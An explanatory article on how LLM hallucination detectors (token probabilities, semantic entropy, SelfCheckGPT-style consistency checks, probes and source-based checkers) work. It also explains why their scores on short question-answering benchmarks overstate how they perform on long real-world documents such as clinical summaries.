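# Why hallucination detectors validated on question-answering benchmarks do worse on real documents

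## What is a hallucination detector asked to do in document work?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by predicting one piece of a word after another. Its text is nearly always fluent and often correct, but fluency is not evidence that the text is correct. A hallucination is a statement in a model's output that is false or that the source given to the model does not support. Such errors were easy to spot in early language models because the text around them was often nonsense. Alansari and Luqman (2025) note in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that current models' errors are as fluent as the rest of the text.

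A hallucination detector scores how likely an output, or part of one, is to be hallucinated. Some detectors use the model's own probabilities, some compare several answers to the same question, and some compare the text with its source. Researchers developed and tested most of them on short factual questions. Developers now offer them as safeguards for document workflows, in which a model reads source documents (a patient's notes, a case file, a stack of submissions) and writes a longer text that someone will act on.

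### True, or supported?

The definition covers two different faults. A factuality error is a false statement about the world, and a faithfulness error is a statement that the source given to the model does not support. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses this distinction as its main division. One of its factuality examples is an answer that credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. For faithfulness, it gives a summary that places the origin of the Nile in the mountain ranges of central Africa, when the source passage places it in the Great Lakes region.

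In a hospital document, factuality and faithfulness to the record can differ within one paragraph. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks the narrative part of a discharge summary against the patient's whole record. One of its sample summaries, written by a language model, concerns a 77-year-old man with acute cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts. The summary attributed his intubation to worsening septic shock, which contradicted the nurses' record that it was for a procedure, and VeriFact marked the claim "Not Supported". Suppose the summary had added that the man lives with his daughter, which he had told a doctor at the bedside but nobody had written down. That sentence would be factual but unfaithful, because it is true but absent from the record, and a checker with only the record could not distinguish it from an invention. A summary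 can also be faithful but false if it repeats a misdiagnosis or an outdated passage that staff have copied forward, and Chung and colleagues warn that records contain both.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) further divides unfaithful statements into intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the source, and extrinsic hallucinations, which add material the source lacks. Annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the machine-written summaries contained a hallucination, and most of the hallucinations were extrinsic. Over 90% of the extrinsic ones were also untrue, so for those systems, a statement's absence from the source was a good sign that it was false.

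A fact's absence from the file is a much less reliable sign of error when the writer knows things that the file does not contain. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, labelled unsupported facts in 100 summaries by doctors and 100 by models. They caution that such facts are common in the doctors' summaries and usually not errors. The doctor may have learned something that nobody documented or that was in another part of the record. Terminology adds to the difficulty. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds several overlapping classifications in use, so two papers that both report "hallucination detection" may have counted different things.

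Neither sense of the word covers omissions. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of discharge summaries for newborns in intensive care, sorts errors into omissions, unsupported assertions and contradictions of the chart. A detector that scores statements can find the last two, but it can't flag an allergy that the summary omits, because there is no statement to score.

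### A trivia answer and a two-page summary

TriviaQA, a dataset used throughout the detector literature, is a good example of the short-question task. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered about 95,000 questions for it from trivia and quiz-league websites. One question is which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War, and the answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. The questions average 14 words. In a sample of 200, almost 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles.

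TriviaQA comes with evidence documents, but detector studies often leave them out. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) gave their models only the questions from TriviaQA and four similar datasets, and the answers averaged 96 characters. A detector in this setting has one claim to judge and no source to compare it with, and the researcher has an answer key.

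In document work, a model might read a 40-page file and write a two-page summary. VeriFact split the summary of the man with cholangitis, which is about 140 words long, into 30 separate claims, from his age to the plan for a repeat procedure in four weeks. At that density, a two-page summary of 900 words would contain about 190 claims. A single score for the whole summary would be of little use to the person who has to find and correct a wrong claim.

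In document work, the detector has a source to check claims against, but the source can be long. Forty pages at 500 words each come to 20,000 words. The line needed to check a claim may be in a single nursing note. If the model invented the claim, no such line exists, and the detector can establish that only by searching the whole file.

The wording is also harder to check. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* reports a summary of a simulated primary care record in which the model attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to worsening control of the disease. A clinician noticed that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the lower one, and that the blood test for long-term control had not yet been done. The false sentence is plausible because worsening control is an ordinary reason to raise a dose. Even splitting such text into claims takes medical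 knowledge. The model used by Chung and colleagues extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot show, from a sentence listing several tests and findings. Clinicians' own prose is also hard to check, since 19.8% of the sentences taken from human-written summaries were not checkable statements, mostly because they were fragments or too vague.

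### Datasets between the two tasks

Two other datasets lie somewhere between the quiz and the case file. For HaluEval, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, had ChatGPT write 30,000 false answers, dialogue replies and summaries on purpose, for example by turning the correct "U.S. Highway 60" into "U.S. Highway 70". These are injected hallucinations. (A smaller part of the dataset consists of 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses that people labelled.)

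*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains natural hallucinations, the errors that models make in ordinary use. It includes nearly 18,000 responses from six 2023 models on three tasks: answering questions from retrieved passages, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data and customer reviews. The first task is an example of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds passages and gives them to the model as its source.

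Sources in RAGTruth and the question-answering part of HaluEval are much shorter than the 40-page file. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) report that the median source in that part of HaluEval is 321 characters long. RAGTruth sources average 381 words, about a fiftieth of the file's length.

Errors are also far more frequent in these datasets than in some real document work. Half of the items in HaluEval's question-answering part are hallucinated, by design. In RAGTruth, 43% of responses contain at least one hallucination, with 29% in question answering and 69% in descriptions of businesses. In a study by Asgari and colleagues, cited in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of model-written clinical notes and found 1.47% hallucinated. They judged 44% of those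 hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or management. Other studies find much higher rates, and *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summarisation, gives a range from 1.47% to 61.6%.

The prevalence of hallucinations (the share of items that are hallucinated) depends heavily on whether the items are sentences or whole documents. If 1.47% of a system's sentences are hallucinated and the errors fall independently, about half of its 50-sentence summaries contain at least one hallucination.

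Documents don't come with an answer key, so someone also has to decide what counts as a hallucination. In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues count any statement that the source lacks, even when it may be true, and include details that the model inferred. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a proposal for judging notes of medical consultations, instead accepts conclusions that a trained clinician would reasonably draw from the symptoms, but treats any dose or drug with no basis in the consultation as hallucinated. Hegselmann and colleagues allow general advice, such as taking one's medicines as prescribed, which the RAGTruth rules would probably count as hallucinated. The same detector output can therefore be right under one set of rules and wrong under another.

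Annotators disagree even when they follow the same rules. Chung and colleagues had three clinicians label every claim as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record. Pairs of clinicians gave the same label 88.5% of the time on claims from the model-written summaries, and 34% of the time on those where at least one clinician had chosen "not supported". Selecting claims this way lowers agreement, since one objection is enough to include a claim and only one of the three pairs agrees in a two-to-one split. But 34% is almost exactly what two-to-one splits would give, so all three clinicians must rarely have chosen "not supported" for the same claim.

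### How to read a detector's score

A detector gives each item a score, and its user chooses a threshold. Every item that scores at or above the threshold is flagged. The invented scores below are for ten answers, four of which are hallucinated.

| Answer | Detector's score | Hallucinated? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | yes |
| 2 | 0.88 | yes |
| 3 | 0.81 | no |
| 4 | 0.73 | yes |
| 5 | 0.62 | no |
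| 6 | 0.55 | no |
| 7 | 0.41 | yes |
| 8 | 0.30 | no |
| 9 | 0.22 | no |
| 10 | 0.09 | no |

With the threshold at 0.60, the detector flags answers 1 to 5. Recall is the share of hallucinations flagged, here three of four, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations, three of five, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of correct answers flagged, two of six, or 33%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 catches the last hallucination and raises recall to 100%, but it also raises the false positive rate to 50%.

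AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated item scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The table has four hallucinated answers and six correct ones, which make 24 pairs. Hallucinated answers 1 and 2 score higher than all six correct answers, answer 4 scores higher than five, and answer 7 scores higher than three. The hallucinated answer therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

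Prevalence affects these measures differently. Suppose there were ten times as many correct answers, with the same spread of scores, and still four hallucinations. AUROC would stay at 0.83, and at the threshold of 0.60, recall would stay at 75% and the false positive rate at 33%. But the detector would now raise 20 false alarms for its three hits, so precision would drop from 60% to 13% and F1 would fall to 0.22.

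Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, a score that measures how much a model's repeated answers to a question differ in meaning. The average covers 30 combinations of model and dataset, all with sentence-length answers and no source document. An AUROC of 0.79 means that a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one in about 79 of 100 random pairs. A hospital or a law office needs to know how many of the wrong claims in a long text the same method would find, and how many correct ones it would flag by mistake. The method may do well on the benchmarks partly because it can recognise unreliable statements wherever they occur, and partly because it is easier to judge one short answer at a time against a fixed key. It is unclear how much of this performance would carry over from trivia questions to a 40-page file.

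## How do the main kinds of detector work?

The five main families of detector measure things that often accompany falsehood, not falsehood itself. Token probabilities, semantic entropy and consistency checks all measure how uncertain a model's output is, meaning how easily the same prompt could have led to a different answer. Probes detect patterns in the model's internal activations that were correlated with errors in the probe's training data. Source checks measure how well the output agrees with a text. How closely any of these measures tracks real errors depends on the task, and all five suit short questions.

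### Token probability

A language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two unfinished sentences to explain how this distribution is linked to factual errors. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model will probably give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one, because Messi appears so often in its training text. After "John Smith is a", many continuations may be about equally likely, so the one the model picks has a good chance of being false.

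Perplexity summarises how improbable the chosen tokens were. For a sentence of J tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_J,

perplexity = exp(−(1/J) × Σ log p_j).

Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The mean of −log p is 0.88 (all logarithms here are natural), so the perplexity is 2.4, as if the model had picked from 2.4 equally likely tokens at each step. If the last token had a probability of 0.9 instead, the perplexity would be 1.2.

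Token entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model did not choose. At position j it is

H_j = −Σ p_j(w) log p_j(w),

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. A chosen token with a probability of 0.5 has the same effect on perplexity whatever the alternatives were. The entropy at that position is 0.69 if a single alternative had the other half, and 2.65 if fifty alternatives had 0.01 each. Manakul and colleagues score a sentence by either the average or the maximum over its tokens. The maximum can be useful because one improbable name in a long sentence barely changes the average.

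These scores take almost no extra computation, since the model computes the probabilities anyway. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a comparison of 22 detectors, measured 2.1 milliseconds of extra time for a classifier that uses only token probabilities. But the user needs access to the probabilities, which some commercial services withhold. To get around this, Manakul and colleagues ran GPT-3's text through LLaMA, an open model, and used LLaMA's probabilities instead. The results were noticeably worse, since one model can assign a low probability to another model's token simply because their styles differ.

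Style is a problem even when a detector uses the right model's probabilities. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, compared the probabilities that OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook, gave to true and false sentences. "Humans don't need water" was about 400,000 times as probable as "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". Much of that gap comes from length, which perplexity corrects for, but rare words lower a sentence's probability at any length. "Kevin Durant is a baseball player" was about 8,000 times as probable as "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which is true but uses an unusual word for a basketball player.

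False sentences can also consist of likely tokens. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest". "Smallest" is a natural choice because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but it makes the sentence hard to finish correctly. GPT-4 completed it by saying that Pluto is the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, when it is the second largest. Each token may look reasonable given the ones before it, so a score that works token by token can miss the error.

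When the answer to a question is a film title, nearly all of its tokens help identify the film, and a low probability usually means that the model could have named a different one. In a discharge summary, most tokens are a matter of phrasing. A doctor could describe the same infection in dozens of ways, and each choice between synonyms raises the entropy without making the summary less accurate.

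### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is meant to remove the effect of wording. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to the same question at a temperature of 1. (Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is; near zero, the model almost always takes the most probable one.) They then group the answers by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups.

The program groups answers by entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" entails nothing on its own, but "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other as answers to "What is the capital of France?" The program compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group. It adds the answer to a group if the two entail each other, and otherwise starts a new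 group. In the main experiments, GPT-3.5 judged whether one answer entailed another.

If p is the share of the answers in a group, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p log p,

with one term for each group. This is the discrete version, which only needs the text of the answers. The standard version weights the answers by their token probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

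One of their examples asks what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The correct answer is a mutation called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answered G12D when given the same instructions. The table shows the calculation for two invented cases in which ten sampled answers are split among three different mutations.

| Meaning | p (8/1/1 split) | −p log p | p (4/3/3 split) | −p log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
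| KRAS G12C | 0.8 | 0.179 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| KRAS G12D | 0.1 | 0.230 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| KRAS G12V | 0.1 | 0.230 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Semantic entropy | | 0.64 | | 1.09 |

The score would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. A threshold of 0.9 would flag the question with the 4/3/3 split and pass the one with the 8/1/1 split.

The calculation doesn't use the correct answer. If eight of the ten answers had named G12D, the entropy would still be 0.64, and the detector would pass a wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently, for example because its training data contained a common misconception.

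Their 2024 results in *Nature* made semantic entropy well known. They tested it on six open models from three families (LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral), with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The questions came from five datasets covering trivia, Wikipedia passages, biomedicine, Google searches and school arithmetic, with 400 test questions from each. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over token sequences. P(True), which lists alternative answers in a prompt and takes the model's probability that the main answer is true, scored 0.698. A classifier that predicts correctness from the model's final hidden state scored 0.687.

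Grouping answers by meaning raised the average AUROC by about 0.10 over plain entropy. Farquhar and colleagues give no standard errors for these averages, but semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. They regard the result as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the test counted every wrong answer as a target, including consistent errors that the method cannot detect.

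Farquhar and colleagues left out the passages that contain the answers because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding such a passage to the prompt raised a LLaMA 2 model's accuracy on TriviaQA from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. In a document workflow the source is always in the prompt, so the entropy will often be low. The AUROC that Farquhar and colleagues published measures how well the method separates right from wrong answers when the model relies on memory.

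The grouping step also suits short answers. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the answers in separate groups and the detector wrongly reported a confabulation. Two paragraphs about the same patient will nearly always differ in some such detail, so Farquhar and colleagues split longer texts into claims before scoring them.

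According to Kossen and colleagues, sampling five to ten extra answers takes five to ten times as much computation as ordinary generation. Grouping the answers adds to this. If all ten answers differ, the program has to compare 45 pairs in both directions, which means 90 entailment judgements for a single question.

### Consistency checks

A consistency check also samples further outputs, but it keeps the original text and tests each part against them. In SelfCheckGPT, the best-known example, Manakul and colleagues generate the main response at a temperature of 0 and then 20 more responses to the same prompt at a temperature of 1. The more samples fail to support a sentence of the main response, the higher that sentence scores.

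The most accurate version prompts a language model to judge whether one sample supports one sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average over the samples. If 6 of the 20 samples support a sentence and 14 do not, it scores 0.70.

A cheaper version uses an entailment model, a smaller program that classifies one text as entailing another, contradicting it or doing neither. Manakul and colleagues take the model's raw outputs for entailment (z_e) and contradiction (z_c) and compute

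P(contradiction) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)),

and again average over the samples. Three further versions look for the most similar sentence in each sample, generate multiple-choice questions from the main response and compare the answers, or flag words that seldom occur in the samples.

Manakul and colleagues tested detectors that check a sentence's consistency with other samples from the same model. They used 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, mostly about people, and annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Random scores would get 73. The version that prompts a language model reached 93.4, and the entailment version reached 92.5. GPT-3's token probabilities reached 83.2 when averaged over a sentence and 87.5 when only the least likely token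 was used. Consistency with other samples was the better signal on these passages, although they contained far more errors than most document workflows would.

The passages had about eight sentences each, so checking every sentence against 20 samples takes about 160 judgements per passage. A 50-sentence summary would require generating 20 more summaries and making 1,000 judgements. Manakul and colleagues suggest the entailment version as the most practical because the prompted one takes so much computation. Users can also reduce the number of samples with little loss of accuracy. With the prompted version, the correlation between passage scores and human ratings was 0.78 with 20 samples and 0.76 with four.

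Like semantic entropy, a consistency check misses any error that the model repeats in every sample. It also has trouble when samples do not mention the point being checked. Suppose a summary correctly reports a patient's penicillin allergy, but most of the samples leave it out. In the prompted version, a sample without the allergy does not support the sentence, so the judge should answer "no" and the score rises. The entailment version has a category for texts that neither support nor contradict each other, but the formula drops it, so the score depends on the ratio between two outputs that may both be small. This problem rarely arises with quiz questions, because every sample attempts to answer the same question.

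### Probes

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, the token's hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state h as its input. In its simplest form it computes

score = σ(w · h + b),

where the function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to examples with known labels. The probe doesn't have to know what any of the numbers mean. It only needs some combination of them to differ between the two classes in its training data. It does need access to the hidden states, which rules out models available only through an interface that returns text.

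Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA is an early probe for false statements. They built a dataset of 6,084 short sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. Most of the false sentences came from swapping facts between rows of a table, which gives, for example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They passed each sentence through a model, recorded the hidden state at the final token, and trained a small neural network with three hidden layers to classify it as true or false. (Many later studies, including Hussain and Kantarcioglu's, use a simpler logistic regression, which has the form of the equation above.)

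To test whether the probe had learned more than the facts of one topic, Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. About half of the sentences were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. With the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. When prompted to classify the sentences itself, OPT-6.7b did barely better than guessing.

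Azaria and Mitchell then had OPT-6.7b write 245 factual sentences, which three people labelled. The probe's accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and it rated too many sentences as true. When they used 30% of the new sentences to choose a stricter threshold, accuracy on the rest rose to 71% with the best layer. Even a move from template sentences to the model's own short sentences required new labels to set the threshold.

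SAPLMA processes each sentence separately, so the final hidden state reflects only that sentence. Azaria and Mitchell warn that in a longer response, the hidden state may carry information from both correct and incorrect earlier statements. They suggest subtracting the state recorded after the previous sentence, but do not test this. Answers to short questions usually avoid this problem because they contain a single statement.

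In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead apply a probe to every token while the model writes. They train it on names, dates, citations and similar items that another language model with web search has labelled as supported or not. Each item's score is the highest among its tokens, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

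Semantic entropy probes are instead trained to predict whether semantic entropy is high or low. For each of many questions, Kossen and colleagues let the model answer, store a hidden state, then sample ten more answers and calculate the semantic entropy. They choose the cut-off that divides the entropy values into the two most compact groups, high and low, and train a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state. Nobody has to label answers as right or wrong, and the trained probe needs no extra samples.

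For the later layers, these probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. This AUROC measures how well the probes imitate semantic entropy. The probes were almost as good as the sampling methods at finding wrong answers. Kossen and colleagues also tested "long" answers, which were about 100 characters, or one sentence.

A version of the probe that uses the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, was only slightly worse. A score at that stage is useful for a quiz, where the system could decline to answer. But in document work, if the prompt is an instruction to summarise a file, a score for the prompt could not show which of the 190 claims in the summary to check.

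A probe may learn a signal that has little to do with error. Kossen and colleagues were suspicious of the very high scores for one LLaMA 2 model on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low semantic entropy because they have so few possible answers. A probe could do well there by recognising that kind of question. This works as long as new inputs resemble the training data, which is easy to arrange with a question-answering benchmark because the training and test questions come from the same collection.

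Running a probe takes little extra time. Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured an added 111 milliseconds for SAPLMA and 1.2 seconds for DRIFT, their own probe, which compares the hidden states of several layers. SelfCheckGPT needed much more computation because they used ten extra samples for it. Most of the effort a probe requires goes into collecting labels before it can be used, and it may need new ones for each model and type of text.

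### Checking against a source

The remaining detectors compare the output with a source text that is supposed to support it. They don't need access to the model that wrote the output, so they work equally well on text written by a person. They measure faithfulness to the source, so even a perfect detector will pass an error copied from it.

The comparison can be the same as in a consistency check. Manakul and colleagues replaced SelfCheckGPT's 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86 for the prompted version, but fell from 0.65 to 0.29 for the version that counts rare words, since a single paragraph is too short to show which words are unusual. A good reference text was better evidence than the model's other answers, provided the method could judge meaning.

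The crudest source check measures how similar the output is to the source. It represents each text as a list of numbers and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The numbers may be word counts, with more weight on rare words, or an embedding, which is a representation learned by a neural network. Similarity is quick to compute but is a poor guide to whether one text supports another. For example, the test sentences for Vectara's *hallucination_evaluation_model* include the pair "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny" and "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg". Neither sentence follows from the other, but a comparison of word counts gives a similarity of 1 because they contain the same words. Embeddings can take word order into account, but two sentences that differ only in the dose of a drug may still have very similar embeddings.

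Entailment models are better suited to the task because they assess whether one text follows from another, as well as whether the two are similar. One example is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) from Vectara, a company that sells RAG software. It receives a premise (the source), a hypothesis (the text to check) and an instruction to determine whether the hypothesis is true given the premise. According to the notes to *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*, a converted copy of the open model, the model outputs two numbers, and the consistency score is the exponential of the second divided by the sum of both exponentials. Outputs of 0.5 and 2.5, for example, give exp(2.5) / (exp(0.5) + exp(2.5)), or 0.88. The converted model takes up about 419 megabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* describes a commercial version, HHEM-2.3, which the company says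 performs significantly better, so a test of "HHEM" may have used either version.

Token-level classifiers show where the error is, which a single score for a premise and a hypothesis does not. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) presents a model that takes the source, the question and the answer together and gives every token of the answer a probability of being unsupported. The model joins neighbouring tokens with a probability above 0.5 into one highlighted passage. In one RAGTruth example, the source describes the third quartile as the lowest 75% of the data, or the highest 25%, but the answer describes it as the "highest 75%". An ideal classifier would highlight just those two words, as the human annotators did.

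Kovács and Recski trained LettuceDetect on RAGTruth, which contains errors that models actually made. Its larger version has 396 million parameters, and they report a speed of 30 to 60 examples per second on one graphics processor. On RAGTruth's test data, it reached an F1 of 79% for detecting whether a response contained a hallucination and 59% for marking the hallucinated characters. LettuceDetect now supports seven languages, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) extends it to Danish and Icelandic. Other detectors, such as ReDeEP, look for signs of hallucination in the internal states of the model that wrote the answer.

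Like other small models, LettuceDetect can process only a limited amount of text at once. Kovács and Recski cut the input at 4,096 tokens, although the underlying model can take 8,192. Every RAGTruth example fits within the 4,096-token limit, since the longest has 2,632 tokens. A 40-page file of 20,000 words has at least 20,000 tokens, about five times the limit, so someone has to select parts of the file before the classifier can run.

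An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that is given the source and the statement and asked whether the source supports the statement. It needs no special training, can give reasons, and often accepts much longer sources than a small classifier, but it is slower and costs more. Vectara's *HHEM v2* also says that LLM judges are inaccurate in many cases, though Vectara sells a competing product.

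Developers can divide the judge's work into stages. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) does this for an Indian chatbot that advises consumers on legal complaints. The system retrieves twice as many legal documents as the chatbot used, so that it is less likely to flag a correct statement for lack of evidence, and summarises the conversation so far. A language model then lists every statement in the reply that might be hallucinated, and a second prompt rates each from 1 to 5 for severity and discards those below 4.

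In a conversation about consumer courts in the state of Tripura, the system's first stage listed four items that did not appear in the retrieved documents: the name of a state commission, two telephone numbers and the phrase "Feel free to ask". The second stage rated their severity, giving the telephone numbers 5, the commission's name 4 and the phrase 1, which removed the phrase from the final list. According to Anaokar and colleagues, the system uses about 2.52 times as many tokens as the chatbot itself. The severity ratings are useful because much ordinary prose has no source and needs none, but they also give the judge a second chance to discard a real error.

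The most thorough systems split the output into claims and check each one separately. Obeso and colleagues describe two of them, SAFE and FActScore. A language model first extracts the individual claims from the text. The system then searches for evidence on each claim, and a model decides whether the evidence supports it. VeriFact follows the same general approach with a patient's record. These systems give a verdict on every claim, along with the relevant evidence for a person to check.

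Obeso and colleagues point out that a single sentence can produce tens of claims, each of which may require several searches and calls to a language model. They consider this too slow for checking text as the model writes it. A two-page summary with 190 claims would need at least 190 searches and 190 judgements. A hospital may accept a delay of a few minutes for a document that a doctor will sign later in the day.

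A detector's accuracy depends on the search as much as on the judge. There is little to search when the input is a short question and a retrieved passage. In a patient's file, the search can miss the one line that supports a correct claim, perhaps because the line is worded differently from the claim, and then even a perfect judge will mark the claim as unsupported.

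## How much of a high benchmark score reflects real detection?

Some of the fall in performance between benchmarks and real documents occurs because the benchmark scores were too high. Two faults in common tests can raise a detector's score without making it better at finding errors. In some datasets, people or other models wrote the answers in advance, and the false ones look different from the true ones. In others, a program labels answers as hallucinated by counting shared words, and many of its labels are wrong. Correcting these faults brings some detectors' scores close to chance, but semantic entropy's score falls only a little. There is also good evidence that errors in source-based text can be detected.

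### Answers written in advance

In the question-answering part of HaluEval, each question has a true answer from HotpotQA, an older dataset, and a false answer written by ChatGPT (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024, *Lynx*). A detector that learned to recognise ChatGPT's style could therefore tell the two apart without checking any facts.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed PARALLAX, their comparison of 22 detectors, to measure how much such differences inflate scores. They used six datasets and twelve open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all 22 detectors with only one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and tested four detectors on two datasets with the other eleven. In four of the datasets (HaluEval, the medical set MedHallu, the general-knowledge set TruthfulQA and a set of questions about legal cases), the prompt already contains the answers. They describe the answers in the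 other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as freely generated.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a baseline with no access to the model as a control. It measures the cosine similarity between the weighted word counts of the false answer and the reference answer. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They conclude that a probe with a similar score on the same dataset may only be detecting differences in wording.

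Unlike any real detector, the baseline uses the reference answer. A correct answer that is identical to the reference has a similarity of 1, and a false answer nearly always has less. The baseline could therefore score close to 1.0 even if the dataset's false answers had no telltale style. Its score can also be a poor guide to how other detectors perform. On the legal questions, the baseline reached 0.89, but the probes SAPLMA and DRIFT scored only 0.48 and 0.53.

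Any detector can use answer length as a cue without consulting the reference. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Progress* that false texts tend to be longer than true ones in all three HaluEval tasks.

PARALLAX's best evidence that supplied answers inflate scores is a second run of DRIFT on HaluEval. DRIFT scored 0.96 on the supplied answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own. The change also replaced injected errors with natural ones, which may have been harder to detect and caused some of the drop. The exact size of the drop is also uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. Two other tables give DRIFT 0.91 and 0.64 on HaluEval, and the three figures for MedHallu are 0.55, 0.89 and 0.40.

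It is also unclear how far the result applies to other studies that used HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe prompts that contain both answers, one marked as correct and the other as a hallucination. In the usual HaluEval test, as *aiXamine* (2025) describes it, each prompt contains only one answer. Reading the labels is a much easier shortcut than recognising the style of a single answer.

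Most established detectors did badly on HaluEval even with the answers in the prompt. Six methods scored above 0.85. Five were Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own, and the sixth was HaMI, an earlier probe, with 0.86. The other established methods scored between 0.43 and 0.58. PARALLAX therefore shows how much a detector can gain from supplied answers if it can exploit them. It is weaker evidence that the high scores in earlier papers came from the same shortcut.

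### HaluBench and RAGTruth

Supervised probes did much better on HaluBench. With Llama 3.3 70B, DRIFT scored 0.915 and SAPLMA 0.911, and both averaged about 0.88 across the twelve models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat these scores as evidence of real detection because they believe the answers were freely generated.

Only the 900 HaluBench items from RAGTruth, about 6% of the total, contain natural hallucinations, which are errors a model made without being asked to. According to Ravi and colleagues, who built HaluBench, about 10,000 of its 15,000 items come from HaluEval. In one of these, the source places two skyscrapers in New York City and the false answer places them in Albany. Another 4,000 items come from four datasets on finance, biomedicine, COVID-19 and reading comprehension. Half of those are correct reference answers, and the other half are false versions that GPT-4o made by slightly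 changing a reference answer.

The probes' score of 0.91 therefore measures mainly how well they separate injected errors from reference answers. Several other results are consistent with the probes relying partly on an easy cue in the text. The text-similarity baseline scored 0.77 on HaluBench in the main table, although a diagram in the same paper puts it at about 0.50. Model size made almost no difference, since DRIFT scored 0.90 with a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.92 with a 70-billion-parameter one. The best detector also needed only about 20 labelled examples to reach its full score. None of this proves that the probes used a shortcut, because a general signal of conflict with the source could produce the same pattern. GPT-4o's small alterations also leave fewer clues in style or length than ChatGPT's invented answers.

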